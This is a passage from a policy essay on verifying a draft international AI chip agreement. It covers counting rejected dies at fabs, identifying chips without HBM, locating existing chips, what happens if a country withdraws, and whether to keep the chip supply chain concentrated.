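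A better method is to make the fab keep its rejects. If it claims that 2.5 million dies failed when only 2.4 million did, it can't divert the 100,000 good dies without leaving the pile of rejects 100,000 short. It could leave the good dies in the pile and try to recover them later, but then 4% of the pile would work, and inspectors who retested 74 dies at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one working die. The fab might also fill the gap with junk dies from extra wafers, so inspectors would also have to count the wafers going in.

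The draft treaty treats broken AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. Extending that rule to rejected dies and stacks would remove most of the uncertainty in the example. Yields don't matter for tracking stacks between plants, because serial numbers would show which tested stacks never reached a packager.

### Chips without HBM

An HBM count would miss about half of the Ascends that Huawei is expected to make in 2026, because the 950PR uses slower memory. If the hidden chips in the example didn't need HBM either, the HBM limit would no longer apply, and the country could use all 100,000 hidden dies. The total at two points of uncertainty would then rise from 50,000 to 65,000.

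The draft's limit on unmonitored chips would still apply, since a group of chips counts if it exceeds the limit on either computing capacity or memory. About 32 Ascend 950PRs would reach the computing limit. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors in fabs and packaging plants to recognise chips by their HBM, but that wouldn't work for these chips. Inspectors would have to look at the logic die instead.

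Die size is a reasonable first test. A die for the 950 is about three times the size of one for a Huawei phone, and American foundry rules already use area and transistor density to identify chips that deserve attention. A designer could get around a size limit by joining many small dies, but would need more elaborate packaging, which inspectors could look for. Logic fabrication is the only stage in the table that an AI chip can't avoid by using different memory or simpler packaging, so a treaty would have to cover it even though the same fabs make phone chips.

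### Chips that already exist

Counting chips at factories will not locate those that left years ago. The draft agreement gives each country 120 days to locate its large groups of chips and move them to declared sites. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which countries would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would suit a small team of inspectors, but it would give governments more time to hide smaller groups.

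If the limit on training stays low, an agreement needs to monitor old chips too, even though new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues argue against ignoring old chips because a hidden cluster is just as dangerous when the rest of the world has more chips. The existing chips with no known owner, perhaps about a million, far outnumber the 50,000 a year in the example. Old chips eventually fail, but cloud companies still rent out six-year-old ones.

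Nvidia makes about half a million AI chips a month, and each one that leaves the factory without a permanent record will be harder to find later. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it starts. This is a good reason to begin recording serial numbers before anyone negotiates a treaty. Belfield's proposed chip agreement likewise starts with unique IDs and a registry, then adds random audits and features built into the chips.

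### If a country builds up capacity and then leaves

A country could join the agreement, import the machines for a large chip industry, and then withdraw. The draft would therefore require the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, to consent to every sale of equipment for making AI chips. Members could normally buy the chips themselves from each other, because chips are useful for only a few years.

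In effect, Washington could veto the sale of an immersion machine to SMIC, and Beijing could veto the sale of an EUV machine to a fab in Arizona. The council would resemble CoCom with the embargoed country as a member. American officials would probably find this very hard to accept. Chinese officials might object more to the draft's limits on research into better chip fabrication, which would keep SMIC behind TSMC as long as the treaty lasted.

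The council could also limit how many AI chips members make each year, but they would still have their fabs. Suppose SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month only for phone chips, and China then withdrew and switched all of those wafers to the Ascend 950. At the yields assumed earlier, China could be making about 375,000 AI chips a month once the first wafers were finished, if it had enough memory and packaging. Other countries would have a few months' warning.

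Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them. Rebuilding them might take a country a decade or more, which would give everyone else far more warning if it left the agreement. They decided against it because they think inspections can work and because people would lose the AI services they already use. A middle course would be to limit the number of advanced chip factories and lithography machines as well as the number of chips. Inspectors can see from the lithography machines how many chips a country could make if it left, but not how many it already has.

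### Keeping the supply chain concentrated

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may one day want to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. This could happen if, for example, chipmaking spreads to so many places that nobody can track new chips. He therefore wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated, partly through export controls on fab tools. At a minimum, he wants the tools to spread only to places likely to accept inspections later. He thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, and that this advantage would be hard to recover once lost.

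China complicates this advice. Barnett expects any agreement to centre on the United States and China, so China would have to accept inspections. Yet the export controls that keep fab tools concentrated may also push China to make its own, a risk Scher and Thiergart acknowledge.

A second supply chain in China would do less damage to an agreement than to an embargo. It would add perhaps a dozen or two important plants to inspect, most of them owned by a few large firms. It might make a deal easier to reach, because China could open its own factories in exchange for access to allied ones. Without them, Beijing would have to leave its AI industry dependent on suppliers that Washington can cut off.

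One drawback is that access to foreign chips would be a weaker incentive to join. Another is that outsiders know much less about Chinese fabs than they did before American toolmakers withdrew their staff. The worst outcome for inspectors would be Chinese companies selling fab tools to countries outside the agreement, which would create new chipmakers that neither side could monitor.

The advice to keep the supply chain concentrated is most convincing for EUV machines, because China may need another decade to make them in volume. It is weaker for packaging equipment and older tools. Controls on those might delay China by only a few years, and they encourage China to build a separate supply chain that inspectors would later have to cover.

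Inspectors also can't wait for metering devices inside the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that devices to meter a chip's use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. They would be ready in the early 2030s at best, and by then China will probably make most of its own HBM. Monitoring through factory records could start much sooner. Barnett suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are. They could also exchange yearly counts of finished chips. Forecasts of Huawei's output for 2026 differ by a factor of more than six, so even an unverified Chinese figure would give American analysts something to test.
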